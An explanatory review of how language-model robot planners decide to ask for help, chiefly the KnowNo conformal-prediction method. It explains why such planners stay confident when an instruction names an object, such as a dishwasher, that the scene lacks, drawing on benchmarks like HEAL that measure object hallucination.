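# Why robot planners do not ask for help about objects they wrongly believe are present

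## How a robot planner decides to ask for help

Some robots use a language model to work out how to follow instructions given in ordinary language. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a passage; a vision-language model also accepts images. Such a model can serve as the robot's planner, the component that turns a person's instruction and a view of the scene into steps such as "pick up the sponge" or "open the top drawer". Planners make mistakes, and one much-studied safeguard is to have the robot ask a person for help when the planner's confidence is divided between several possible steps. This works reasonably well for vague instructions, but it helps much less when the planner is confident and wrong. That can easily happen when a plan depends on an object that most kitchens have but the robot's kitchen lacks.

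### From an instruction to a step

The planner's input contains the person's instruction, information about the surroundings and, usually, a few solved examples from other scenes that show the form an answer should take. A vision-language planner can take the camera image directly. A text-only planner depends on a perception system, typically an object detector, to turn the image into a written list of objects. This list, the scene description, can be as short as "on the counter there is a Coke, a bottled unsweetened tea and a Pepsi". Apart from a fixed sentence or two about drawers and bins, a text-only planner may have no other information about the room.

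The planner's output is also text, such as "pick up the Coke and put it in the top drawer", which a separate controller converts into arm movements. In longer tasks, the cycle repeats. For example, the system in *Inner Monologue* (2022) keeps adding text about the surroundings to the planner's prompt while the robot works.

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. These probabilities sum to one and depend on the preceding text (*Certain but not Probable?*, 2025). Most confidence scores in this field, the numbers a planner attaches to candidate steps, come from these probabilities.

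### KnowNo

A help trigger is a rule for deciding from such scores whether the robot should act or ask. The best-known one is KnowNo, short for "know when you don't know", which Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023).

An obvious approach would be to read off the probability of each candidate step as a whole sentence. The trouble is that a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it depends heavily on length, and a long correct step can score below a short wrong one. KnowNo avoids this by turning planning into a multiple-choice question:

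1. The planner generates four candidate next steps that differ in meaning.
2. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. A new prompt presents the scene, the instruction and the five lettered options, and requests a single letter. The probabilities of the five letters are the confidence scores.
4. The software keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. The options that remain form the prediction set.
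5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

In a simulated tabletop task, the robot asked for help less often when scoring used letters instead of whole sentences. When the options varied most in length, it asked in 100% of cases with sentences and 79% with letters. When the options were similar in length, it asked in 32% of cases with sentences and 18% with letters.

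When the robot asks for help, the person reads the surviving options and picks one. If none of them is right, the person stops the robot. If "an option not listed here" has survived and is the correct choice, the person supplies the missing step and the robot continues from there. In practice, the software rephrases the options as an ordinary question. For example, suppose the robot could put the peanut butter on a blue plate or a green plate, and one plate is for foods the person likes and the other for foods the person dislikes. The software asks, "Do you like peanut butter or not?" Ren and colleagues note that their set-up does not consider people volunteering information about what the robot has observed.

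Ren and colleagues open with an example of the kind of case the scheme suits. A metal bowl and a plastic bowl stand on a counter, and someone says "Place the bowl in the microwave, please." In their illustrative scores, putting the plastic bowl in the microwave gets 0.44 and putting the metal bowl there gets 0.41. Putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin gets 0.08, and putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin gets 0.03. Only the first two options pass the threshold of 0.21, so the robot asks "Which one, plastic or metal?" and the person chooses plastic. A wrong guess could have damaged the microwave or started a fire. The robot asks because two objects in the scene fit the word "bowl" about equally well, and the planner's probability is split between them.

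### Where the threshold comes from

KnowNo computes the 0.21 threshold by conformal prediction, which uses labelled past cases to set a threshold that keeps the right answer in the prediction set at a chosen rate. If a designer picked the number by feel, nothing would connect it to how often the robot gets things right. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), conformal prediction needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the distribution of the data.

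The designer first chooses a tolerable error rate, ε, say 0.15, and collects N calibration cases from the same mix of situations that the robot will later meet. For each case the planner generates and scores its five options as usual, and a person marks the correct one. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. Each case then receives a score of its own:

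score = 1 − (confidence in the correct option)

A case scores 0.10 if the planner gave the correct option 0.90, and 0.85 if it gave that option only 0.15. A higher score therefore means the planner rated the correct option lower.

The next step is to sort the N scores from lowest to highest and take their (N+1)(1−ε)/N quantile, q, which is the score at rank (N+1)(1−ε), rounded up. With 400 cases and ε = 0.15, the rank is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q is the 341st score. In a new scene, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.79, the threshold is 0.21, as in the microwave example.

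The reason this works is a simple argument about ranks. Suppose that a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. It too has a score, although nobody knows it yet, because nobody has marked the correct option. Leaving ties aside, that score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, and whenever it does, the correct option's confidence reaches the threshold. So the prediction set contains the correct option in at least 85% of cases, on average over all cases. This is the coverage guarantee. (The "+1" in the formula counts the new case itself.)

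That average also covers all the sets of calibration cases a designer might have collected, and a designer usually has only one. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate somewhat more strictly, so that the promised rate holds with 99% probability for the set they have. With 400 cases and a target of 85%, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

If a person is available to answer the robot's questions, a guarantee that the planner will keep the correct option with some minimum probability is also a guarantee of a minimum success rate. If the correct option is the only one left, the robot carries it out. If other options remain with it, the person picks the correct one. The plan fails only when the planner has ruled out the correct option, provided that the person answers faithfully and the text given to the planner describes the scene correctly.

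The argument does not require accurate confidence scores. Poor scores produce a lower threshold, larger prediction sets and more questions. Ren and colleagues tested this by replacing their usual model, Google's PaLM 2-L, with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B regardless of content. KnowNo still reached its target rate of correct plans in the kitchen task described below, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

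Two extensions cover more realistic tasks. When a task takes several steps, each step changes what the robot meets next, so the steps can't be treated as independent cases. The method instead treats the whole sequence as one case and scores it by the planner's lowest confidence in any correct step. When several answers are acceptable, such as either of two sodas, calibration uses the one in which the planner has the most confidence.

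### How much help KnowNo asked for

The natural baseline is a rule that uses the same letter probabilities without calibration. It adds options to the set, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes the target, for example 85%. Both rules can reach a high success rate by asking often enough, so they should be compared by how many questions each needs to reach the same rate.

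Ren and colleagues first compared the methods in simulation, with a robot arm and a table holding three bowls and three blocks in three colours. Each instruction was vague in one of three ways: it described an object indirectly ("receptacle" for a bowl), left the number open ("a few blocks"), or left the position open ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). With 200 trials per method in each setting, KnowNo needed less help for the same success. Its advantage grew as the instructions became vaguer, reaching 24% at some success levels.

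A real arm then sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the prompt. Over 50 trials, KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and the uncalibrated rule at 72%, and both had the same rate of correct plans (76%).

In the kitchen experiment, a mobile robot stood near drawers and bins at an office counter with three objects on it. Some instructions were clear ("Bring me a Coke"). Others did not specify which drawer to use, could lead to something unsafe, or used a pronoun that took common sense to resolve, such as "it is rotten" when the counter held an apple and a bottle of water. None of the listed instruction types involved a request for a missing object. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases and the uncalibrated rule in 81%, and both produced correct plans in 87%. With either method, the robot completed about 76% of tasks, because its controller sometimes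 failed. A robot that never asked had a correct plan in only 62% of cases.

Ren and colleagues put the reduction in requests for help at 10 to 24%. The kitchen figure of 14% is the drop in percentage points from 81% to 67%, which is a relative reduction of about 17%. A robot that asks for help two times out of three is hardly independent, but the tests were deliberately very ambiguous. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) count 170 ambiguous instructions among the 300 in the kitchen set. They also reran the kitchen experiment with a later version of GPT-3.5 and got similar results, with help in 80% of cases and success in 79%.

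Later systems mostly keep the rule and change other parts of the method. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) adds a stage of reasoning before the conformal step and reports fewer unnecessary questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies prediction sets to a vision-language model that checks the predicted outcomes of a robot's actions, and warns that poorly chosen scores produce large sets, which make the robot ask too often. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concerns models that produce the robot's actions directly. It sets the threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, rather than by scoring individual steps.

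### Other triggers

KnowNo needs the probabilities of the option letters. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most commercial interfaces do not provide token probabilities. OpenAI and DeepSeek were exceptions when *Certain but not Probable?* appeared in late 2025. They returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which would usually be enough to cover the five letters.

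The simplest alternative is to ask the model whether it is certain. In the version Ren and colleagues tested, the planner is shown a few examples, then proposes one step and labels it "Certain" or "Uncertain". This did well at some success levels, but the designer cannot adjust how cautious the robot is, and the person gets no options to choose from. It may still be the better choice on harder tasks. On AmbiK, a collection of 2,000 written kitchen tasks, Ivanova and colleagues found that the label gave more accurate predictions than KnowNo in most of their comparisons, all of which used models from 2024 or earlier.

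A model can also state its confidence as a percentage. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that this adds almost no overhead and works with any model, but that the numbers tend to be high, round and overconfident. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, reran KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks with Llama 3 models and measured the rank correlation between each kind of score and actual success, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the kitchen, different methods of asking the model for its confidence scored between 0.11 and 0.25, compared with 0.34 for KnowNo's letter score. On the tabletop, they scored between 0.16 and 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the letter score. None of these scores is a strong guide to whether a plan will work, and the letter score beat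 every stated-confidence method in the kitchen but not on the simpler tabletop task.

Other systems decide whether to ask for help by running the planner several times and checking whether its answers disagree. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) draws 15 answers to the same instruction, varying the solved examples in the prompt and shuffling the order of the objects in the scene description. If the instruction is "pick a block" and the scene has a red, a yellow and a blue one, the answers vary among the three colours. The system measures the average distance between the named objects in a numerical representation of word meaning and compares it with a threshold that the designers derive from instructions known to be clear. If the distance is above the threshold, the system prompts the model to assess whether the robot could do the task at all. If the output is yes, the system treats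 the instruction as ambiguous and asks the user a question. This method takes a lot of computation because the model runs 15 times at every step. It can also fail. Ren and colleagues used a similar method and found scenes in which none of 20 runs produced the correct option.

Some systems combine signals. In *CommCP* (2026), several robots explore a building to answer questions about it. A robot multiplies each answer option's score by the probability that the model outputs "Yes" when asked whether it is confident given the current view. The robot accepts an answer only if exactly one of the resulting scores is high enough.

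### A mug and no dishwasher

Suppose the scene description for a kitchen lists a mug, a plate, a sponge, a kettle, a sink and a cupboard. It correctly omits a dishwasher, because the kitchen doesn't have one. A visitor who has not looked around says, "Put the mug in the dishwasher." The planner generates four steps, and the software adds the fifth option. The letter probabilities below are invented, and the threshold is 0.21, as in the microwave example.

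| Option | Confidence score | Reaches 0.21? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the mug in the dishwasher | 0.88 | Yes |
| Put the mug in the sink | 0.05 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | No |
| Put the plate in the dishwasher | 0.02 | No |
| Put the mug in the cupboard | 0.01 | No |

Only one option remains, so the robot picks up the mug and starts a step that it cannot finish. It does not ask the visitor, who could have resolved the problem in a sentence. The robot should have reported that there is no dishwasher. None of the four generated steps does that, so the correct choice is "an option not listed here", which has a score of 0.04. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would include this option, but the robot would also ask about many instructions that it now carries out without a question. In the microwave example, it would have had to offer the recycling bin as a possible place for the plastic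 bowl.

Scores this lopsided are plausible. Ivanova and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested rarely asked for help. They think this is probably because the models, especially GPT models, gave their top option a much higher score than the rest. Their tasks could not test the mug example, however, because all 1,000 of their kitchens contain a dishwasher.

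## What a hallucinated object is and how it enters a plan

The dishwasher in the mug example is a hallucinated object because the plan treats it as present, but the kitchen doesn't have one. People use "hallucination" for many kinds of false output from language models, so counting cases requires a stricter definition. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposed one for robots and measured how often 12 models produced hallucinated objects.

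### The definition

The definition compares two sets. O is the set of objects in the scene, and F(y) is the set of objects that the planner's output, y, mentions. The output contains a hallucinated object if

there is an object o in F(y) such that o ∉ O.

In the mug example, F(y) contains the mug and a dishwasher, but the dishwasher is not in O. A second clause covers object states, such as "on" or "dirty", and counts any state outside a fixed allowed set.

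Likelihood plays no part in this. A dishwasher and a giraffe count equally if the kitchen has neither. The planner's confidence is irrelevant too.

Establishing what O contains is harder. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the perception system gets the scene right, and they check the output against the scene description. On a real robot, that description can be wrong. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework with a reference world (what is true), a view (what the model can observe of it) and a rule for which source to trust when sources disagree. For a household robot, the kitchen is the reference world and the scene description is only a view of it. The trust rule matters when a visitor mentions a dishwasher that the scene description doesn't list.

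### Three ways in

Suppose the object detector mistakes a white cupboard door for a dishwasher and adds "dishwasher" to the scene description. The planner sends the mug there. It has reasoned correctly from a false description, so checking the plan against that description reveals no error. Some systems rely on this kind of check. *SCOPE* (2026), which generates practice tasks for robots from a map of the objects in a scene, verifies that every object and location in a task appears in the map, so a task that uses a false entry would pass. Researchers face the same problem when they build tests. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to list the objects in 1,250 images, and they warn that its mistakes can carry over into their benchmark's labels.

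Now suppose that the scene description is correct and the person says only "Wash the mug." The planner produces "put the mug in the dishwasher", although neither the person nor the description mentioned a dishwasher. Supplying unnamed objects is normally part of a planner's job, since people say "cut the bread" and expect the robot to find a knife. *VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by shortening instructions without changing the task, for example from "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". The tasks were still possible, but the success rate of six robot-planning systems fell by about 20% in relative terms. In the mug example, the planner's mistake is to supply an object that the room lacks, when the robot could wash the mug in the sink with the sponge.

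The third way a hallucinated object enters a plan is through the instruction, as in the earlier example, where the visitor asks for the dishwasher and the planner treats it as present. The dishwasher is a missing referent, an object that the instruction names but the scene lacks. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put knives in a dishwasher that isn't there. It might leave them in an empty cabinet or try to press buttons on a bare wall.

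| Where the error starts | Does the instruction name a dishwasher? | Does the scene description list one? | Does comparing the plan with the description reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception system | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Planner | No | No | Yes |
| Instruction | Yes | No | Yes |

All this applies to written plans. Vision-language-action models turn images and instructions directly into movements, so there may be no word such as "dishwasher" to check, and researchers have to look at what the arm does. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that had learned to put salad dressing in a basket. When the dressing was removed, the arm still made a grasping motion where it usually stood. When the dressing was there but the instruction was a string of meaningless letters, the arm followed nearly the same path as usual. The model was probably repeating a learned movement, which is a different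 fault from accepting a person's mistaken claim. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) compares normal runs with runs in which something the task requires is no longer true. Models often kept approaching the original target, and their early movements were close to those in the normal run.

### Cases that are easy to confuse with it

A plan may mention an object the robot has not seen yet. For example, the scene description may omit a colander because it is behind a cupboard door. A strict comparison with the description would count any mention of the colander as a hallucination, even if the plan is right. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLN-NF* that one viewpoint is not enough to establish that something is absent. Their benchmark requires a robot to search the right room before it reports that it can't find an object. They also warn that simply adding a "not found" option to a navigation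 model can make it stop searching too early.

Some planners include unseen objects on purpose. In *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026), a language model guesses which room and container a missing object is likely to be in. The system adds the guess to its map and replaces it if the robot looks there and doesn't find the object. A plan that treats the location as a guess leaves open whether the object is there, as in "Look for a colander in the cupboard." The step "Take the colander from the cupboard" assumes the colander is there, so if the house has none, the plan contains a hallucinated object.

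A plan can get a property wrong for an object that does exist, such as when it calls for the blue drawer and the only drawer is white. Chakraborty and colleagues count wrong states separately from wrong objects. In their examples, a model gave a chair the state "ARRANGED" and a coffee filter the state "INSIDE coffee_maker", neither of which the simulator allows. They did not study errors about number, spatial relations or attributes such as colour.

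Chakraborty and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a plan calls a real object by another name, such as "washing machine" when the scene description lists a "washer". This is harsh, because the machine is there, but the mismatch can still stop a controller that looks objects up by their exact names. In one case, the model's goals used two names for the same object, putting the detergent in a "pail" and the "bucket" next to the basin.

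*TaskGround* (2026) reports a similar fault. The planner had a complete list of the scene's objects, hundreds of them, each numbered, and the task included fetching bread. GPT-4o wrote placeholders such as "bread_id" instead of the numbers, and the simulator stopped. GPT-5 completed the task. The bread was in the scene, and GPT-4o had only failed to identify it correctly.

Sometimes a planner substitutes a real object for the missing one. This may be the most worrying case, because every object in the plan exists and the plan is still wrong. One task in *HEAL* was to turn on a washing machine in a scene that had a bathroom and a shower but no washing machine. The resulting goal was to turn on the shower. In another case, the output included a statement that there was no cat to pick up, followed by the goal of picking up some clothes. Neither goal contains a hallucinated object, so both pass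 the test. These examples come from Claude and Gemini models, which had the lowest hallucination rates in the study.

### How Chakraborty and colleagues provoked hallucinations

The study builds on an existing benchmark for language-model planners, with tasks from two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The model receives text descriptions of a task and a scene. It then writes goals, such as "the washing machine is on" or "the soap is inside the washing machine", in a formal notation called linear temporal logic. Later modules turn these goals into actions, so an invented object in the goals affects everything that follows.

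Chakraborty and colleagues created mismatches between task and scene in four ways, which gave 2,574 prompts:

| Change | Example | VirtualHome prompts | BEHAVIOR prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor: the task mentions extra objects that are not in the scene | "Find the basket of clothes past the microwave" | 338 | 100 |
| Removal: the scene description loses an object that the task needs | A laundry task with no washing machine | 582 | 678 |
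| Synonym: the scene description uses other names | "Washer" for "washing machine" | 338 | 100 |
| Contradiction: objects from an unrelated scene replace all the original ones | A laundry task with only a table and a plate | 338 | 100 |

Adding a distractor or substituting a synonym leaves the original goals correct, but after a removal or a contradiction the model should produce no goals. This standard is strict for a laundry task that lacks only the soap, but reasonable for one that lacks everything it needs.

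None of the four changes imitates a perception error, because the scene description is always treated as true. The removal and contradiction prompts also combine the other two ways a hallucinated object can enter a plan. Some tasks name the missing object ("Turn on washing machine"), while others leave the planner to supply it, such as the computer and keyboard needed to write an email. The published rates don't separate these two cases.

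Two metrics, both adapted from research on image captions, measure the result. The first, CHAIR, is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated:

CHAIR = hallucinated objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

If the output mentions a mug, a sponge, a sink and a non-existent dishwasher, CHAIR is 25%. The trouble is that a longer output with the same false object gets a lower score. The second metric, POPE, avoids this by starting from the objects known to be missing and checking whether each one appears in the output:

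POPE = missing objects mentioned ÷ missing objects checked

If the dishwasher is the only missing object on the checklist, the same output scores 100%.

### What they found

Hallucinated objects were fairly rare on the original prompts. In VirtualHome, CHAIR ranged from 0% to 5.6% for every model except a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, which reached 19.7%. The altered prompts raised the rates sharply. The table gives POPE scores in VirtualHome for two small models and four larger ones.

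| Model | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.0% | 46.6% | 28.3% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.7% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 27.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 36.6% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 50.9% | 7.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 20.1% |

The larger models almost always ignored an absent object that the task mentioned only in passing. When the task depended on the absent object, most of them did little better than the small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, mentioned about half of the removed objects, slightly more than either small model. Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination falls as models get larger therefore holds much better for objects mentioned in passing than for objects the task depends on.

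The small models' distractor scores also look worse than they are. In one prompt, the task was to put books on a shelf without bumping into a printer, although there was no printer. The model added the goal of not touching the printer, which counts as a hallucination but would do no harm.

Rates were lower in BEHAVIOR, where task descriptions are closer to the required goals and leave less for the model to fill in. The two metrics can differ widely in BEHAVIOR. On its contradiction prompts, 73.1% of the objects that Gemma 2 9B mentioned were hallucinated, but it mentioned only 19.7% of the missing objects on the checklist. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 31.9% and 9.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored zero on both metrics.

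Models invented some missing objects more readily than others. When both the washing machine and the soap were missing from a laundry task, models tended to invent the washing machine but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to how often laundry and washing machines appear together in text, which leads a model to assume a washing machine when a task mentions laundry.

Careless reading of the scene description can't explain all of this. Two of the small models, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they answer. On one laundry task, the reasoning included "the washing machine isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied", and the model decided to include it. More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.9% on VirtualHome's contradiction prompts with its reasoning mode on and 47.1% with it off.

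Outputs without hallucinated objects could still be wrong. Chakraborty and colleagues took such outputs from five larger models in VirtualHome and counted how many were empty or were refusals. For the contradiction prompts, the share ranged from 17% for Mistral Large to 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a single object had been removed, it was between 3% and 20%. The other outputs contained goals for whatever was in the scene, as with the shower.

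### Pictures and corrections

A planner that can see the room might do better than one that reads a list. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with three small vision-language models. They used only VirtualHome's distractor prompts because the other changes would have required new images.

| Model | Image only | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
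| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |

Measured again by POPE scores, text alone worked slightly better than an image alone, and the combination worked best. Even with both, the models mentioned about a quarter to a third of the absent objects. The text in this test was a correct list from the simulator, so a robot whose own detector writes the list might not get the same benefit.

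Two further experiments, again in VirtualHome, tested whether three small models would correct themselves when given feedback on their first answer. One kind of feedback was only a statement that the response was inconsistent with the scene and a request to try again. The other listed the false objects after the words "The scene does not contain".

The general warning helped a little. On contradiction prompts, it reduced the POPE score from 66% to 59% for Llama 3 8B, from 67% to 61% for Gemma 2 9B and from 71% to 55% for Qwen2.5 14B. Naming the objects reduced the scores further, to 25%, 35% and 42% respectively. On distractor prompts, naming the objects nearly solved the problem, reducing scores from 61–81% to 0–5%.

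A small model can usually drop an object that the task doesn't need once feedback names the object. When the task can't go ahead without the object, the model often puts it back in the plan, even after being told explicitly that the scene doesn't contain it. The better form of feedback, which names the false objects, also requires a source other than the planner to identify them. In these experiments, that source was a correct scene description.

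### What the study leaves open

Chakraborty and colleagues recorded which objects the models mentioned but not how much probability the models gave them, so their results can't show whether a help trigger would have caught the errors. A model that split its probability between the dishwasher and the sink would count the same as one that put nearly all of it on the dishwasher. The study also examined only written goals and did not carry out any plans.

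The models Chakraborty and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and a full repeat on newer ones does not seem to exist. Ogunleye, Abdelrahman and Lourentzou (2026) came closest in *3D-VCD*, where they reran the distractor prompts on two of the original small models while testing a method for reducing hallucinations. Before they applied the method, CHAIR was 2.6% for Llama 3 8B and 4.1% for Qwen 14B, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues had reported 8.2% and 15.8% in BEHAVIOR. This large gap suggests that the exact rates depend heavily on the set-up, so the pattern across the four kinds of prompt is more reliable than any single figure.

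Other studies from 2026 suggest that newer models have improved more on some parts of the problem than on others. They are much better at recognizing what is in view. When Liu and colleagues asked models directly about things in view in simple grid worlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong 0.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 3.7%, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. Invented objects also seem to be a minor problem in long plans. In *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote detailed plans for 100 cooking tasks. References to nonexistent things accounted for only a small share of the errors that stopped a plan. Mistakes such as reaching for an egg while already holding a bowl were far more common.

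Going along with a false statement seems harder to eliminate. Liu and colleagues placed misleading notices in some of their grid worlds and found that models consistently relied on the notices over their own observations. An instruction that names an absent object puts a planner in a similar position. Yeke and colleagues found that six models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, refrained from acting on only 41.3% of such instructions.

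## Why an expected but absent object gets a high confidence score

There are reasons to expect a planner to give a high confidence score to a step that uses a non-existent dishwasher, though it can also be unsure, and a help trigger could then detect that doubt. The score compares possible steps and does not measure whether the objects in them exist. A familiar scene also creates expectations that a weak observation won't overturn, and running the planner again mostly repeats them. None of these reasons is conclusive, and much of the evidence comes from trivia questions and image descriptions, so applying it to robots takes some inference.

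### Choosing a step and believing in an object

KnowNo's letter scores measure how each option compares with the other four. The planner never has to give a separate score for whether the kitchen has a dishwasher.

Suppose there were such a number. The planner gives "put the mug in the dishwasher" a score of 0.96, but the evidence from the room supports only a 0.10 chance that a dishwasher exists. The step can't succeed without one, so

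P(success) ≤ P(dishwasher exists) = 0.10.

This limit holds no matter how the two numbers depend on each other. If 0.96 is the chance that the step is right given that the dishwasher exists, the chance of success is 0.96 × 0.10, or just under 10%. Multiplying the two numbers is one possible fix, but an ordinary help trigger uses only the 0.96, so the robot acts without asking.

The planner has the scene description in its prompt, so if the description lists no dishwasher, any step that uses one should lose probability and "an option not listed here" should gain it. If there were a 0.10 chance of a dishwasher, a perfect planner would give this fifth option about 0.90, and the robot would not head for a dishwasher.

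KnowNo allows that but doesn't guarantee it. The five scores must sum to one, so a poor option can still score highly if the others are worse. Suppose the planner's raw weights are 96 for the dishwasher, 2 for the sink, 1 for the fifth option and 0.5 for each of the other two. If the missing entry in the scene description cuts only the dishwasher's weight, to a tenth of its original value, the dishwasher's score falls to 9.6 ÷ 13.6, or about 0.71. The sink's score rises to about 0.15, which is still below the 0.21 threshold used in the earlier examples, so the robot doesn't ask. To have any effect, the doubt would also have to add weight to the fifth option, whose wording doesn't mention missing objects.

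For planners that use images, a high confidence score is also a poor substitute for a direct estimate of whether an object is present, because a model's confidence is a separate signal from its answer. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* that one can change while the other stays the same.

### How an expectation survives a look at the room

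An object is prior-consistent if it matches what is usual for a scene, whether or not it is in this one. A dishwasher is prior-consistent in a kitchen and a giraffe is not. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a look at the room should change such an expectation. In terms of odds, it is

odds after looking = odds before looking × P(observation if present) ÷ P(observation if absent).

In this invented example, 90% of kitchens of this kind have a dishwasher, so the odds before looking are 9 to 1. The robot looks once, and its object detector lists no dishwasher. Detectors can miss a dishwasher, especially one behind a panel that matches the cupboards. This detector lists no dishwasher in 30% of kitchens that have one and in 90% of kitchens that don't. The odds are therefore multiplied by 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or one third, and fall to 3 to 1, which is still a 75% chance that the kitchen has a dishwasher.

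| Information | Ratio | Odds of a dishwasher | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical kitchen, before looking | None | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One look, no dishwasher listed | 1/3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The same look, plus an instruction that names a dishwasher | 1/3 × 5 | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| A thorough search, no dishwasher listed | 1/90 | 1 to 10 | 9% |

The third row shows the result if people ask for a dishwasher five times as often in kitchens that have one. That ratio might be fair for someone who lives there. The visitor in the earlier example has not looked around, so the request is no evidence that there is a dishwasher, and the correct figure stays at 75%. A planner that treats every speaker as well informed would give 94%. In the last row, the robot searches so thoroughly that it would miss a real dishwasher only 1% of the time, so its failure to find one outweighs the expectation.

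Much of this reasoning is sound, so it is hard to call it a fault. A person who glanced at the same kitchen would also expect a dishwasher and would usually be right. But 75% leaves a good deal of doubt, and the sensible response is to look again. A score for the best of five steps may not reflect that doubt.

Language models do not literally carry out this calculation, and they can do worse than it would. In Chakraborty and colleagues' laundry tasks, models added washing machines even though a correct scene description should have reduced the chance that one was present to zero.

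Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, apply the same rule to the objects that vision-language models mention when they describe images. One classifier estimates from the model's internal signals whether an object is real, after training on equal numbers of real and false objects. Another estimates it from surface features alone, such as how late in the description the object appears. If the first gives f and the second g, the combined probability is

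fg ÷ [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)].

With f = 0.25 and g = 0.90, this comes to 0.75, the same as after one look at the kitchen. The separate training matters because a classifier can do well on average by relying on expectation alone. In their data, a classifier that ignored its input and labelled every object as real would have been right more than 84% of the time.

### Does the error start in the language or in the picture?

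When a text-only planner has a correct scene description, a false expectation of an object must come from what the model learned from text. Researchers disagree about the cause in planners that take images. The error could come from the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, or from the language decoder, which writes the output.

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026, not the group behind KnowNo) attribute the error to the decoder. They collected yes-or-no questions that the model LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly about objects in photographs, such as whether there is an elephant. They bypassed the decoder and measured how closely the encoder's representation of the image matched its representation of a phrase such as "a photo of an elephant". This test gave the right answer for 83% of the questions.

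They also compared the model's output probabilities with and without the image. The two sets were much closer when the model was wrong (a divergence of 0.46) than when it was right (1.20), as one would expect if the image had little influence on the wrong answers. In one example, the image shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model answers "seven" with or without it.

The 83% accuracy is weaker evidence about absent objects than it looks, because most of the cases involved real objects that the model had wrongly said were not there. The test's precision of 83.7% and recall of 98.3%, together with its accuracy, imply that the object was in the picture in about 82% of the cases. A test that always output "yes" would therefore have scored almost as well as the encoder did. When the object was absent, which is the case that matters for the dishwasher, the encoder test was right only about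 15% of the time.

In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead attribute 80% of false objects to misleading visual features and only 8.6% to language. They selected 200 images that reliably led LLaVA-1.5 to invent objects and asked it for a full description of each. They then examined its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. The weights for a false object often pointed to something that looked like it, for example a microwave for an invented television or a black notebook for an invented laptop. When they blanked out the five image patches with the highest weights for each false object, 74% of the false objects disappeared from the descriptions.

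Che and colleagues used a different test to estimate the causes. When they added visual noise until little of the image remained, the model still mentioned about 20% of the false objects. It also still mentioned 43% of these when image patches were removed. They attribute this group, 8.6% of all the false objects, to language. They attribute the 80% that disappeared under noise to visual features and the remaining 11.4% to other causes.

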